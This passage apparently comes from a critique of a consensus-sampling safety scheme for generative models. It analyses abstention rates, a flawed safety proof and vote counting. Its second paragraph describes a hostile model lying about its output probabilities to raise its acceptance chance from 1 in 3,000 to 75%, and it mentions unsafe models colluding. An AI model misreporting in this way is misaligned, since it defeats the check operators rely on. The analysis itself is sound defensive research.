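Abstention was much more common in simulations for *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), averaging 72% when fewer than half of the models were unsafe and 83% when unsafe models colluded. The paper proposes a version that never abstains. After R rejections, it returns one of the rejected outputs, chosen by a second rule. In the first setting, 83% of all runs ended with an output from a safe model, compared with 20% for the original algorithm. Most of that gap comes from answering more often, since about 72% of the outputs the original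 did return came from safe models. The new version's safety proof also treats the chance of reaching the second rule as negligible, but that chance equals the original's abstention rate, which averaged 72% in the first setting.

A witness run by someone else creates another problem because the guarantee assumes that the reported probabilities are true. Suppose the hostile model in the three-model example reports a probability of 0 for its own unsafe output instead of 0.9. The two smallest values are then 0 and 0.0001, and the chance of acceptance rises from 1 in 3,000 to 75%. The operator therefore has to run the models or measure the probabilities independently.

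Even with true probabilities, consensus sampling is a poor way to count ordinary votes. Suppose six witnesses each answer a yes/no item correctly with probability 90%, and G always answers incorrectly. With s = 4 and R = 3, consensus sampling returns the wrong answer 13% of the time and abstains 1% of the time. If the six vote independently, a simple majority of all seven is wrong only 1.6% of the time, because it combines their votes while consensus sampling returns one witness's answer.
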